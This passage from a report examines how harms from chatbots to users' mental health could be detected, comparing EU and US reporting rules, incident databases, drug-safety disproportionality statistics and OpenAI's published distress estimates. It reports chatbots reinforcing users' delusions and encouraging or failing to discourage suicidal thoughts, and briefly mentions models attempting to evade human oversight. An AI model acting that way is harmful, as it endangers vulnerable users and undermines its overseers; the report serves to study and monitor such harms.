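The other duty matters more for chatbots. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models that presumably includes those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since August 2025, these providers have had to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets reporting deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health.

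The AI Act's reporting duty is the closest existing equivalent to a drug company's, but it gives the company more discretion. Drug manufacturers have to treat an unprompted report as a suspected reaction, but under the AI Act an incident counts only if the AI led to the harm, at least indirectly. A provider that considered a user's psychosis a coincidence could decide it had nothing to report. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports, so outside researchers may be unable to check how providers decide.

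### Voluntary collections

Without official channels, researchers and support groups have relied on collections of reports that anyone can contribute to or that software compiles from the news. These collections differ greatly in size and quality.

The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 incidents, but they include car crashes, deepfakes and wrongful arrests as well as harm to chatbot users. Its entries draw heavily on press coverage. Reiter describes it as much larger than the Human Line Project's collection, but less carefully edited. He adds that most people haven't heard of either, so they will never send them a report.

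The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor in which software groups news articles into incidents and writes a description of each. One entry, *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits*, covers worsening mental health, encouragement of self-harm and several lawsuits over deaths. A researcher counting entries would treat all of these as one incident.

The same entry also warrants caution because its automated explanation includes the conclusion that the systems' use "has directly caused significant harm", although the lawsuits only allege that chatbots caused the deaths. A drug safety assessor would have recorded suspected reactions and left the cause open. The OECD states that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

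Collections built from news reports over-represent deaths, teenagers and lawsuits because the press prefers to cover them. Someone who loses a job after a month of mania is unlikely to appear. The Human Line Project is more likely to hear of such a case because it takes accounts directly from users and families. This makes it the best of the three for finding unexpected harms, although it attracts people who already blame a chatbot and gave Morrin and colleagues only 185 usable reports.

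### Proposals in Congress

In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service told Congress that much of what is known about how people interact with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. It suggested that Congress consider funding longer studies. Others want Congress to require reports.

On 22 April 2026, the American Medical Association wrote to the leaders of three congressional groups on AI and digital health (Becker's Behavioral Health, *AMA urges federal oversight of mental health chatbots*). The association's summary, *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*, lists a request to mandate continuous safety monitoring and "reporting of adverse events". The summary concerns chatbots in mental health care, but it does not specify whether that includes general-purpose chatbots that people use for support, or who would have to report to whom.

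Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff have introduced the *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act* (SAFE KIDS Act), which would create a national channel for reporting incidents involving children. The bill's text (June 2026) would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, 180 days after enactment to set up a way for parents, teachers, researchers and others to report incidents. Companies would also have to run their own channels and could not punish employees who raised concerns about child safety.

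Unlike the final version of Adam's Law, the bill covers data access for researchers. The FTC could give them anonymised audit data, and would have to provide anonymised case studies of safety incidents on request, subject to safeguards.

However, its sections on incident reporting would not require companies to report the harms they learn of. The FTC would have to publish standards for what people can report, and most of the examples in the bill describe what a chatbot produced, such as sexually explicit or manipulative content. A father might know only that his daughter had stopped sleeping and believed she was being watched. He could have trouble showing that his report qualified unless the FTC also accepted reports of what happened to the child.

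The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. These include attempts by models to evade human oversight. California's SB 53 (2025) already requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Both measures are mainly about catastrophic risks and loss of control, so a user's psychosis would probably not qualify under either.

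Congress would have to combine parts of these bills to create what the medical association asked for. Companies would have to report, as in Moran's bill, and the reportable events would be harms to people's health. Curtis and Schiff's bill already includes a public channel for everyone else, which is the other half of a drug reporting system.

### How the channels compare with a drug safety report

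| Channel | Who reports what | Who receives it | Start | Could it reveal an unexpected harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US drug safety report** | Companies must forward serious, unexpected events within 15 days. Patients, relatives and doctors may report any suspected harm. | FDA | In operation | Yes. Analysts search reports from all companies together. |
| **California SB 243** | Operators report a yearly count of crisis referrals and describe their protocols. | Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data | July 2027 | No |
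| **Oregon SB 1546** | Operators publish a yearly count of crisis referrals and their protocols. | The public | By 31 December each year | No |
| **Adam's Law: operators' channels** | Anyone may report an incident that concerns a child's safety. | The operator | July 2027 | Yes, but only the operator would see it, and only for its own products. |
| **Adam's Law: state channel** | Consumers may complain about a companion chatbot. | Attorney General | By January 2028 | Possibly, if staff look for patterns. |
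| **Adam's Law: audits** | Outside auditors assess whether the operator follows the law. | Operator. The Attorney General and the public get summaries. | By January 2029 | Unlikely |
| **UK Yellow Card, for software** | Anyone may report harm from a medical device, and its maker must report serious incidents. | MHRA | In operation | Yes for regulated therapy apps, but general-purpose chatbots appear to be outside it. |
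| **EU AI Act: most capable models** | Providers must report serious incidents that their models led to. | AI Office | August 2025 | Possibly, but the provider judges the link and the reports may stay private. |
| **EU AI Act: high-risk systems** | Providers must report serious incidents. | National authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 | Rarely for general-purpose chatbots, which are not normally high-risk. |
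| **AI Incident Database and OECD monitor** | Contributors, editors and software gather mostly news stories. | The public | In operation | Usually only after journalists have noticed it. |
| **Human Line Project** | Users and relatives describe what happened to them. | A support group | In operation | Yes, but few people know of it. |

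## Can disproportionality statistics find chatbot harms?

A regulator that gathered reports about every chatbot in one database would soon have too many to read closely. Drug regulators have the same problem, and they often start with disproportionality analysis. This statistical method tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. It suits spontaneous reports because it doesn't require knowing how many people use each product.

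Disproportionality analysis has found real harms in drugs. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) gives the example of pioglitazone, a diabetes drug. An analysis found a possible link with bladder cancer, later studies supported it, and the drug's label changed. Charles Khouri, a drug safety researcher in Grenoble, estimated that perhaps 60% to 70% of the label changes made after drugs go on sale come from databases like the FDA's.

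### The two-by-two table

In this invented example, a database holds 10,000 reports about chatbots, and 90 of them describe delusions.

| | Delusion | Any other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot A** | 30 (*a*) | 970 (*b*) | 1,000 |
| **All other chatbots** | 60 (*c*) | 8,940 (*d*) | 9,000 |

Delusions make up 3% of A's reports and about 0.67% of the others'. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second, which gives 4.5. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides odds instead of shares. The odds are 30 to 970 for A and 60 to 8,940 for the others, so the ROR is 4.6. The two measures are close when the harm is rare in both rows.

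The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the observed number of reports divided by the number expected if delusions had nothing to do with the product. It is 0 when the two numbers are equal and rises by 1 each time the ratio doubles. A has a tenth of all reports, so its expected number is a tenth of the 90 delusion reports, or 9. It has 30, so its IC is log₂(30/9), or 1.74.

| Measure | Formula | Chatbot A | Usual threshold |
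|---|---|---|---|
| **PRR** | [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] | 4.5 | At least 2, with chi-squared at least 4 and at least 3 reports |
| **ROR** | (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) | 4.6 (95% interval 3.0 to 7.2) | Lower end of the interval above 1, with at least 3 or 5 reports |
| **IC** | log₂(observed / expected) | 1.7 after shrinkage (lower limit 1.1) | Lower limit above 0 |

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) gives the thresholds for the PRR. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from those expected if product and harm were unrelated. It is about 55 for Chatbot A, far above the threshold of 4.

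Evans and colleagues applied their thresholds to Yellow Card reports about 15 new drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% were probably effects of the patients' illnesses, and 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation. A chatbot regulator would find this sorting harder because chatbots have no label listing known reactions and many users would already have been ill.

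### Why Bayesian methods shrink small counts

Suppose there is one report of a harm when 0.1 are expected. The ratio of observed to expected reports is 10, but a single report could easily be a coincidence. A hundred reports when 10 are expected give the same ratio, but that excess is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Bayesian methods account for this difference by first assuming that the product and the harm are unrelated, then moving away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. One simple version, which *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* applies to eye drops, adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers of reports. The single report's ratio then falls from 10 to 1.5/0.6, or 2.5, while the ratio for the hundred reports falls only to 9.6. Chatbot A's IC barely changes, from 1.74 to 1.68.

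Using a lower limit on the IC is more cautious still. The limit is about −2.5 for the single report, so there is no signal. It is about 1.1 for Chatbot A, or roughly twice the expected number of reports.

Regulators can also adjust the thresholds. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) recommends reducing false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, since a drug that raises a risk only modestly may never produce a high ratio. This matters for chatbots because a small increase in a common harm could affect many people.

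### Why a signal is not a rate, a cause or a ranking

The 30 reports about Chatbot A could come from one million users or 100 million, and the PRR would be 4.5 either way. A high ratio also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, since people prone to delusions might, for example, prefer A because it has a more realistic voice.

The PRR also cannot rank products by safety. Suppose A has 100 million users, and Chatbot C, one of the others in the table, has 5 million. Of C's 1,000 reports, 10 are of delusions, so its PRR is only 1.1. But C has two delusion reports per million users, while A has 0.3. Ranking the two by PRR would put them in the wrong order, at least by reports per user.

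Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues advise against such comparisons even for drugs, because reporting habits differ between products (*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, 2024).

People can complain about almost anything a general-purpose chatbot does, so unrelated complaints can also lower the PRR for a harm. If a faulty update led another 1,000 people to report bad tax advice from A, delusions would fall to 1.5% of its reports and the PRR would fall to 2.25, even though delusions had not become less common among its users. A regulator could largely avoid this by analysing only reports of harm to health.

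### When every chatbot causes the same harm

If all chatbots made delusions worse, and delusions accounted for 3% of the reports about each one, every product's PRR would be 1 and the analysis would show no signal. The result would be the same if the share were 30%.

This failure occurs because the method assumes, as the European Medicines Agency states, that the comparison reports cover a varied mix of products, most of which do not cause the harm. That is reasonable for a drug database, where reports on antibiotics and blood pressure tablets provide a background for those on antidepressants. A database that holds only chatbots has no such background. The assumption is also doubtful for delusions in particular, since every chatbot in Au Yeung and colleagues' simulation reinforced them to some degree.

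The PRR can also miss a harm that dominates the database. Clinicians judged that 55% of the Human Line Project's reports described delusions. If the comparison products had the same share, no chatbot's PRR for delusions could exceed 100/55, or about 1.8, which is below the usual threshold of 2, even if all of its reports described delusions. Reports from a support group for people with delusions are therefore poorly suited to this statistic, though they can be an excellent source of cases.

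### When one large product hides another

Masking occurs when one product has so many reports of a harm that they raise the background rate against which the other products are compared. In this invented database, delusions make up four times as large a share of reports for Chatbot B as for the smaller products, but an even larger share for a dominant product.

| | Delusion reports | All reports | Share |
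|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot B** | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| **Dominant product** | 400 | 8,000 | 5% |
| **The rest** | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

The products other than B together have 405 delusion reports among 9,000, or 4.5%. B's PRR is therefore 2/4.5, or 0.44, which a careless reader might take to mean that B protects people. When the dominant product is excluded, B's PRR is 4.0 and its chi-squared is about 9, which is enough for a signal. B also passes the ROR threshold but narrowly misses the IC threshold, because it supplies half of the remaining reports and this raises its expected count.

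*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that important masking is uncommon in large drug databases. Thousands of drugs contribute to the background in those databases, so few can dominate it. The chatbot market is much more concentrated. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of chatbot users at around 80% at the start of 2024 and 60% at the end of 2025.

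Masking can be substantial even among drugs. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched more than 20 million FDA reports for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. As a check, they included 34 drugs with no plausible link to the condition. These drugs should have had RORs near 1, but all were below 1 and the median was 0.16. When they removed the drugs that dominated the reports, other estimates rose about 2.35-fold.

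Analysts should calculate each ratio with and without the largest product. This would not help detect a harm common to all chatbots, because the remaining products would have the same proportion of reports describing it.

### Publicity and lawsuits

Suppose 7 of Chatbot A's 1,000 reports describe delusions, about the same share as for other chatbots. A newspaper then runs a front-page story about how A convinced a man that he was a prophet, and 20 people who would otherwise have kept quiet report similar experiences. A now has 27 delusion reports among 1,020, and its PRR rises from about 1 to 4. The 20 new reports may all be true, but the ratio rose because the story made A's users more willing than other chatbots' users to report delusions.

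A news story linking one chatbot to delusions can raise the share of delusion reports for that product, an effect drug safety specialists call notoriety bias. A story about chatbots in general would distort comparisons between products less, because it would raise the share for all of them.

Lawsuits can have a much larger effect. Qi and colleagues found an ROR of 157.9 for osteonecrosis with tenofovir disoproxil, an antiviral drug that was the subject of mass litigation in the United States. Lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. Among reports from health professionals, the ROR was 6.33, close to the 6.24 in Canadian data. Litigation had inflated the figure about 25-fold, although some signal remained.

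Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, so a chatbot database would probably have the same problem. Counting only health professionals' reports is less attractive here because it would discard the reports from relatives. It would be better to record who sent each report, whether a lawyer was involved and how the reporter heard of the scheme. Analysts could then check whether a signal remains after they exclude the reports that publicity prompted.

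Asking about a harm also produces more reports of it. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) discusses esketamine, a nasal spray for depression. Its US safety programme solicits reports of sedation and dissociation (a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings), and dissociation had a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of about 1,600. A chatbot operator that asked distressed users about unusual beliefs could look far worse than one that never asked.

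### Duplicates, vague codes and changing versions

A man's wife, mother and psychiatrist might each report his psychosis. If nobody notices, one case is counted as three and meets the minimum number of reports. Qi and colleagues removed more than 4 million duplicate rows from the FDA's data by matching case numbers, but the same case can also arrive through several channels under different numbers. They also compared treatment dates, sex and country in the 12,392 records with a usable date of onset, and found that another 1,215 were probably duplicates. Including a conversation identifier in chatbot reports would make duplicates easier to match.

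Vague codes cause errors in either direction. If coders file a third of the delusion reports for every chatbot under "distress", A's 30 reports become 20 and the others' 60 become 40. The PRR is still 4.5, but fewer cases support it. If only the other operators code badly, the ratio is wrong. Suppose their users sent 120 delusion reports and the operators filed half of them under "distress". A's PRR should then be 2.25, but it appears to be 4.5 because A's operator kept better records.

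Existing codes for AI incidents are too broad for this purpose. The AI Incident Database lists an entry about ChatGPT users with severe delusions under "Overreliance and unsafe use", and one about chatbots that allegedly harmed people with eating disorders or a history of self-harm under "Exposure to toxic content". Someone searching for psychosis would have to read the entries. A chatbot register could adopt the terms for psychiatric symptoms in MedDRA, the medical dictionary that drug regulators use, and add its own terms for what the chatbot did.

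Very narrow codes would split similar cases across different codes. The European Medicines Agency suggests combining terms when a reporter without specialist training could not be expected to choose between them. By that test, "grandiose delusion" and "religious delusion" might belong together, because a husband whose wife thinks she is a prophet could reasonably pick either.

Changes in the product can dilute a signal too. Suppose 100 of A's 1,000 reports concern a version that was live for two weeks, and 6 of those 100 describe delusions, as do 6 of the other 900. Delusions then appear in 1.2% of all A's reports, and A's PRR against the other chatbots is 1.8, which is below the threshold. The PRR for the two-week version alone is 9, but an analyst who knew only the brand name would miss this signal.

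### Comparing versions and features

Comparing versions of the same chatbot can reveal a harm that other chatbots share. If delusions made up 1% of reports about every company's older models and 3% of reports about the newer ones, comparing brands would show no difference, but each company's new model would have a PRR of 3 against its old one.

Publicity could produce the same result if the press discovered the problem in the meantime. Comparing release dates can partly rule this out. Suppose five companies introduce long-term memory in different months, and at each company the share of reports that describe delusions rises soon after its own launch. A single news story could not easily explain all five rises.

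The best comparison is between versions that an operator assigns to users at random during the same weeks. Both groups see the same headlines and should be equally prone to illness. The operator also knows how many people are in each group, so it can compare reports per user and does not need a PRR.

Under-reporting is still a problem. Suppose the old version harms 1 user in 10,000, the new one harms 2 in 10,000, and a million people use each. That makes 100 cases for the old version and 200 for the new one. If only 6% are reported, as with a typical drug reaction, the operator receives about 6 reports for the old version and 12 for the new one. Chance could easily explain that difference. With 10 million users in each group, the operator would receive about 60 and 120 reports, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

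Analysts could compare features such as voice mode across brands in the same way, but users choose which features to use, so the groups may differ in other ways.

The equivalent problem with drugs is called confounding by indication, as in the asthma inhaler example. Patients who take esketamine already have severe depression and a high risk of suicide before their first dose. In a study that Omachonu and colleagues describe, esketamine had an ROR of 5.75 for completed suicide compared with all other drugs. When the researchers compared it with venlafaxine, another antidepressant, the signals for suicide and attempted suicide disappeared, but the signal for suicidal thoughts remained.

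A comparison group can also be too similar to the product being studied. Cutroneo and colleagues point out that if a cancer drug damages the heart, the signal may disappear in a comparison with other cancer drugs, because many of those damage the heart too. Likewise, comparing one companion app only with other companion apps could hide a harm that they all cause. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

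Dividing the data more finely produces more false signals. If a regulator tested 20 versions for 50 kinds of harm, it would run 1,000 tests. With the usual 95% interval, about 25 would produce a signal by chance even if no version caused any harm. Requiring a minimum number of reports would remove some of these false signals, but it would also hide real harms in versions that were live for only a few days.

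### Comparing groups of users

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs reports about only one product. It checks whether a user group's share of the reports exceeds its share of the product's users by a factor the analyst sets in advance, such as 2.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on whether each new report will come from that group. If the group is not over-represented by the chosen factor, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups and an alarm set at 290, the chance of even one false alarm is at most 10%. This holds however often the analyst checks the results, so there is no need to wait until the end of the year.

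The researchers tried the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With a factor of 2, the betting version would have flagged myocarditis in men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and in boys aged 12 to 17 in early May, after 241 reports. This was a test on past data, and someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis.

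Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but 25% of its delusion reports, which is 2.5 times their share of users. If alert parents cause harmed teenagers to be reported up to twice as often as the average harmed user, the true risk among teenagers could be as low as 1.25 times the average. The analyst has to assume the factor of two because it can't be calculated from the reports.

The test also requires data on the make-up of the user population. Operators could supply estimated ages, but nobody knows what share of users have had psychosis. Even with complete data, the test would miss a harm that affected every group equally.

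### Following reports over time

A regulator could watch for a sudden rise in reports instead of comparing products. If a database usually receives 20 delusion reports a month, chance variation has a standard deviation of about √20, or 4.5. A month with 35 reports would be more than three standard deviations above normal, which would trigger an alert even if every chatbot had contributed to the rise.

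It is difficult to decide how many reports are normal. If reports rise from 20 to 35 while the number of users grows by half, the expected number is 30, and 35 is unremarkable. Publicity or a new reporting form can also cause a jump. The rise in Vanderbilt's cases after the release of GPT-4o is hard to interpret for similar reasons.

Analysts can instead follow the PRR over time. This removes the effect of a general increase in reports about one product, but it brings back the problem of shared harm. The ratio also changes slowly once a product has many old reports, because a bad month adds relatively little to the total. The European Medicines Agency says researchers have done little to establish how well either approach works.

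Mengesha and colleagues try to separate growth in use from growth in harm. They estimate that US users had 4 million conversations seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in an estimated 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of conversations with these failures rose, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%.

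This shows why a rising count need not mean a more dangerous product, but the estimates are rough. The researchers calculated the number of bad replies by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate from OpenAI's own tests, even for other companies' chatbots. The apparent improvement therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's figures, and it is in the replies, not in what happened to users.

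### Comparing chatbots with other products

The most direct way to detect a harm that all chatbots share is to use a database that also covers other digital products, such as social media, video games and meditation apps. Suppose delusions make up 3% of 10,000 chatbot reports and 0.4% of 10,000 reports about other products. The PRR for chatbots as a class is then 7.5, even though delusions make up the same share of every chatbot's reports.

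The result depends heavily on which products and complaints the database includes. If half of the reports about other products concern scams and unwanted charges, an analyst could reasonably exclude them. Delusions would then make up 0.8% of the remaining 5,000, and the PRR would fall to 3.75. Comparing chatbots with medicines would be even worse, because so many drug reports describe rashes and nausea that almost any psychiatric harm would look unusually common in chatbot reports.

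Coders would also have to classify delusions by symptom, not content. People seldom blame a video game for the belief that a chatbot is conscious, so a code for that belief would by definition produce a high ratio for chatbots.

Even a good comparison group would help little with common harms. Many people with depression who have never used a chatbot have suicidal thoughts, so a few extra cases among millions of users would be hard to detect in reports. Omachonu and colleagues point out that this is why the FDA based its warning on antidepressants on placebo-controlled trials rather than spontaneous reports. Disproportionality analysis works best for rare, distinctive harms, such as bromide poisoning after dietary advice. It should also work better for delusions than for suicidal thoughts, because new delusions are less common.

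### Has anyone tried it?

No one appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incident reports as of December 2026. The closest work, a framework by Mengesha and colleagues, compares estimated trends but does not test one product against others.

Existing collections would not support a disproportionality analysis. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases from 2025 involving chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matching entries. Three cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general. The smallest usable table needs at least three reports about a single product, plus many about other products and other harms.

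Many entries also cannot be assigned to one product. The AI Incident Database's entry on eating disorders and self-harm lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as allegedly implicated, along with five companion and role-play services. In a two-by-two table, this news report would count against all eight services.

Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech and a co-author of the framework, has helped build a tool that uses a language model to sort the database's entries by type of harm and severity. According to TIME, nobody has fully validated the tool. Better sorting would help with vague codes, but it cannot add cases that no journalist covered.

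### Avoiding the mistakes of drug research

If a regulator builds a public database of chatbot harms, anyone will be able to calculate a PRR from it within minutes. That could lead to many poor studies, as it has in drug safety. Retraction Watch reports that about 100 studies searching the FDA's adverse event database for signals appeared in 2021 and 600 in 2024. In July 2025 the journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* decided to stop accepting disproportionality studies based on that database. *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems*, a September 2025 statement, blames public access and easy online tools for a "deluge of low-quality, misinterpreted research".

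According to reviews cited in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024), more than 75% of published disproportionality studies left out details needed to repeat the analysis, such as the threshold or the comparison group. More than 66% over-interpreted their results, for example by claiming that a drug caused the harm or by calculating a risk from reports alone.

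READUS-PV is a 14-item checklist agreed on by 34 experts from universities, companies and regulators. Researchers should explain why the analysis is worth doing, justify how they defined cases and chose the comparison group, and state whether anyone read the individual reports. The experts thought a ratio had little value unless someone had read them. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* objects that nobody has yet shown that the checklist reduces false alarms. The checklist covers how to describe a study, so a researcher could follow every item and still report a signal that came from a newspaper story.

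Chatbot researchers could adopt most of the checklist unchanged and add the model version and the dates of major press coverage. They should also publish their choice of comparison group before they see the results. Otherwise an operator could try several groups and report only the one that makes its chatbot look safest.

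## What can company logs and health records show that reports cannot?

Disproportionality analysis can only detect harms that someone reported. Active surveillance means searching existing records for harms, whether or not anyone has reported them. It can supply the denominator that spontaneous reports lack, and its results depend less on publicity.

### How Sentinel works

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to set up active surveillance of medicines on sale. The full Sentinel System launched in February 2016 after a pilot, and the FDA uses it alongside its other surveillance tools.

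The FDA's Sentinel system draws on insurance claims and electronic health records, which list patients' diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. Each insurer or health system keeps its own records, converts them to a shared format, and removes or masks details that directly identify patients, according to Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*. If the FDA wants to know whether one drug causes more heart attacks than another, each organisation runs the same program on its own records and sends back only the results. Records for about 138.7 million people are currently receiving new data, according to Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

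After spontaneous reports linked the asthma drug montelukast to psychiatric problems, the FDA used Sentinel to compare asthma patients taking it with others using inhaled steroids. The Sentinel Initiative's *Singulair (Montelukast) & Neuropsychiatric Adverse Events* reports no higher risk of depression or self-harm among those taking montelukast. But there were too few suicides to analyse, according to the AAAAI, an association of allergy specialists. Apata's *Assessing the Risk of Intentional Self Harm in Montelukast Users* notes that the diagnosis codes for self-harm varied in accuracy.

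The FDA still required a boxed warning for montelukast in 2020, because the benefit might not justify the risk for patients with mild symptoms, who could take other medicines. According to HCPLive, a nationwide Swedish study, *Montelukast Use and the Risk of Neuropsychiatric Adverse Events in Children* (2025), also found no support for a link. Chatbot researchers should expect similar difficulty with suicide, which is rare even in very large databases.

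Chatbot operators have much better exposure data than drug regulators, who can usually see who collected a prescription but not who took the tablets. Operators' logs can show when each person used the chatbot, for how long and in which version. However, operators seldom learn what happened to the person. If someone stops writing, the operator cannot tell whether that person lost interest, went into hospital or died. Health systems record what happened to patients but have poor data on chatbot use. The Vanderbilt and Danish researchers could find it only where a clinician had written it down.

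An operator also has to search its logs for the relevant harms. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### What OpenAI has counted

OpenAI published its first estimates of distress among ChatGPT users on 27 October 2025.

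| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| **Suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| **Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer estimated that 560,000 of them showed signs of psychosis or mania. The same calculation gives 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning.

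OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) only outlines the method. The company wrote detailed guides to each kind of sensitive conversation, reviewed its definitions with outside experts and used the guides to measure real conversations. The company warns that its estimates may change significantly as its definitions, methods and users change, and that later figures may not be comparable. Some people appear in more than one row of the table.

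Most newer figures from the large operators do not measure the share of users in distress. In 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, which describes the chatbot's replies. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that about one in 1,300 Claude conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, but this share of conversations cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's shares of users. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have conversations about suicide or self-harm, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

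None of OpenAI's estimates separates harm that ChatGPT caused from other distress. About 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia, roughly four times the 0.07% of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI could therefore have found the same share whether ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health or had made a tenth of those 560,000 people ill.

A series of estimates would be more useful than a single one. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler objects that the company left out historical figures that would show whether things had improved. He suggests regular public reports, perhaps quarterly.

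### False alarms when the signs are rare

A detector's sensitivity is the share of people with real signs of psychosis or mania whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it doesn't flag. If 0.07% of a million users, or 700 people, show real signs, a detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 630 of them.

| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct alerts** | 630 | 630 |
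| **False alarms** | 999 | 9,993 |
| **People missed** | 70 | 70 |
| **Share of alerts that are correct** | 39% | 6% |

Most of both detectors' alerts are wrong, despite their apparent accuracy, because people without signs outnumber people with them by more than 1,400 to one. Across 900 million weekly users, the better detector would produce about 1.5 million alerts a week and the other about 9.6 million. Staff could read only a small sample. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

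False alarms also inflate the estimate of how common the signs are. The better detector flags 0.163% of users, more than twice the true 0.07%. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the formula gives the true figure, 0.07%. If the analyst wrongly believed the rate was 0.15%, an error of 0.05 percentage points, the formula would give about 0.014%, a fifth of the true figure.

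A safer method is to have clinicians read a random sample of the alerts. With 1,000 alerts, they could estimate the share of correct alerts to within about three percentage points. The people the detector missed are much harder to count, because reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 14,000 unflagged users to find one. OpenAI acknowledges accepting some false alarms to catch more real cases, but its announcement does not include the detector's error rates.

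### Deciding what to count

The definition of a mental health conversation can affect the measured rate even more than the choice of detector. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*. They found that 0.21% of conversations qualified when the definition required a real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% qualified when it covered any mental health content, which would include a student's essay on depression.

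The higher figure, 4.90%, is also less reliable than it looks, because false alarms could account for all of it. According to epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), the classifier had 95% specificity when checked against 370 human-coded conversations, meaning it wrongly flagged about 5% of those that didn't qualify. The false-alarm rate across the whole collection was probably lower, since most ordinary conversations are easy to classify, but a sample of 370 is too small to show how much lower.

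Mengesha and colleagues' framework requires analysts to define their terms before they count. They fill in a sentence called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" In the case study on self-harm, the subject is conversations between US users and conversational AI systems, and the opportunity for harm is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the AI encourages these or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

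Analysts then estimate exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, separately from the harm itself. They use the two trends to place the problem in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the problem is "unclassifiable".

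In the self-harm study, estimated exposure tripled from 2024 to 2025 while harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, so Mengesha and colleagues classified the problem as "mitigating". They also ran a simulation that allowed their harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%, so the classification is only somewhat more likely than not.

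Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 could be far too high. Their rate of harmful replies comes from OpenAI tests that use conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. They also applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to every chatbot and to both years, so their estimate of exposure tripled only because the number of users did. The downward trend in harm per conversation is more credible, because newer models did better on the same kind of test.

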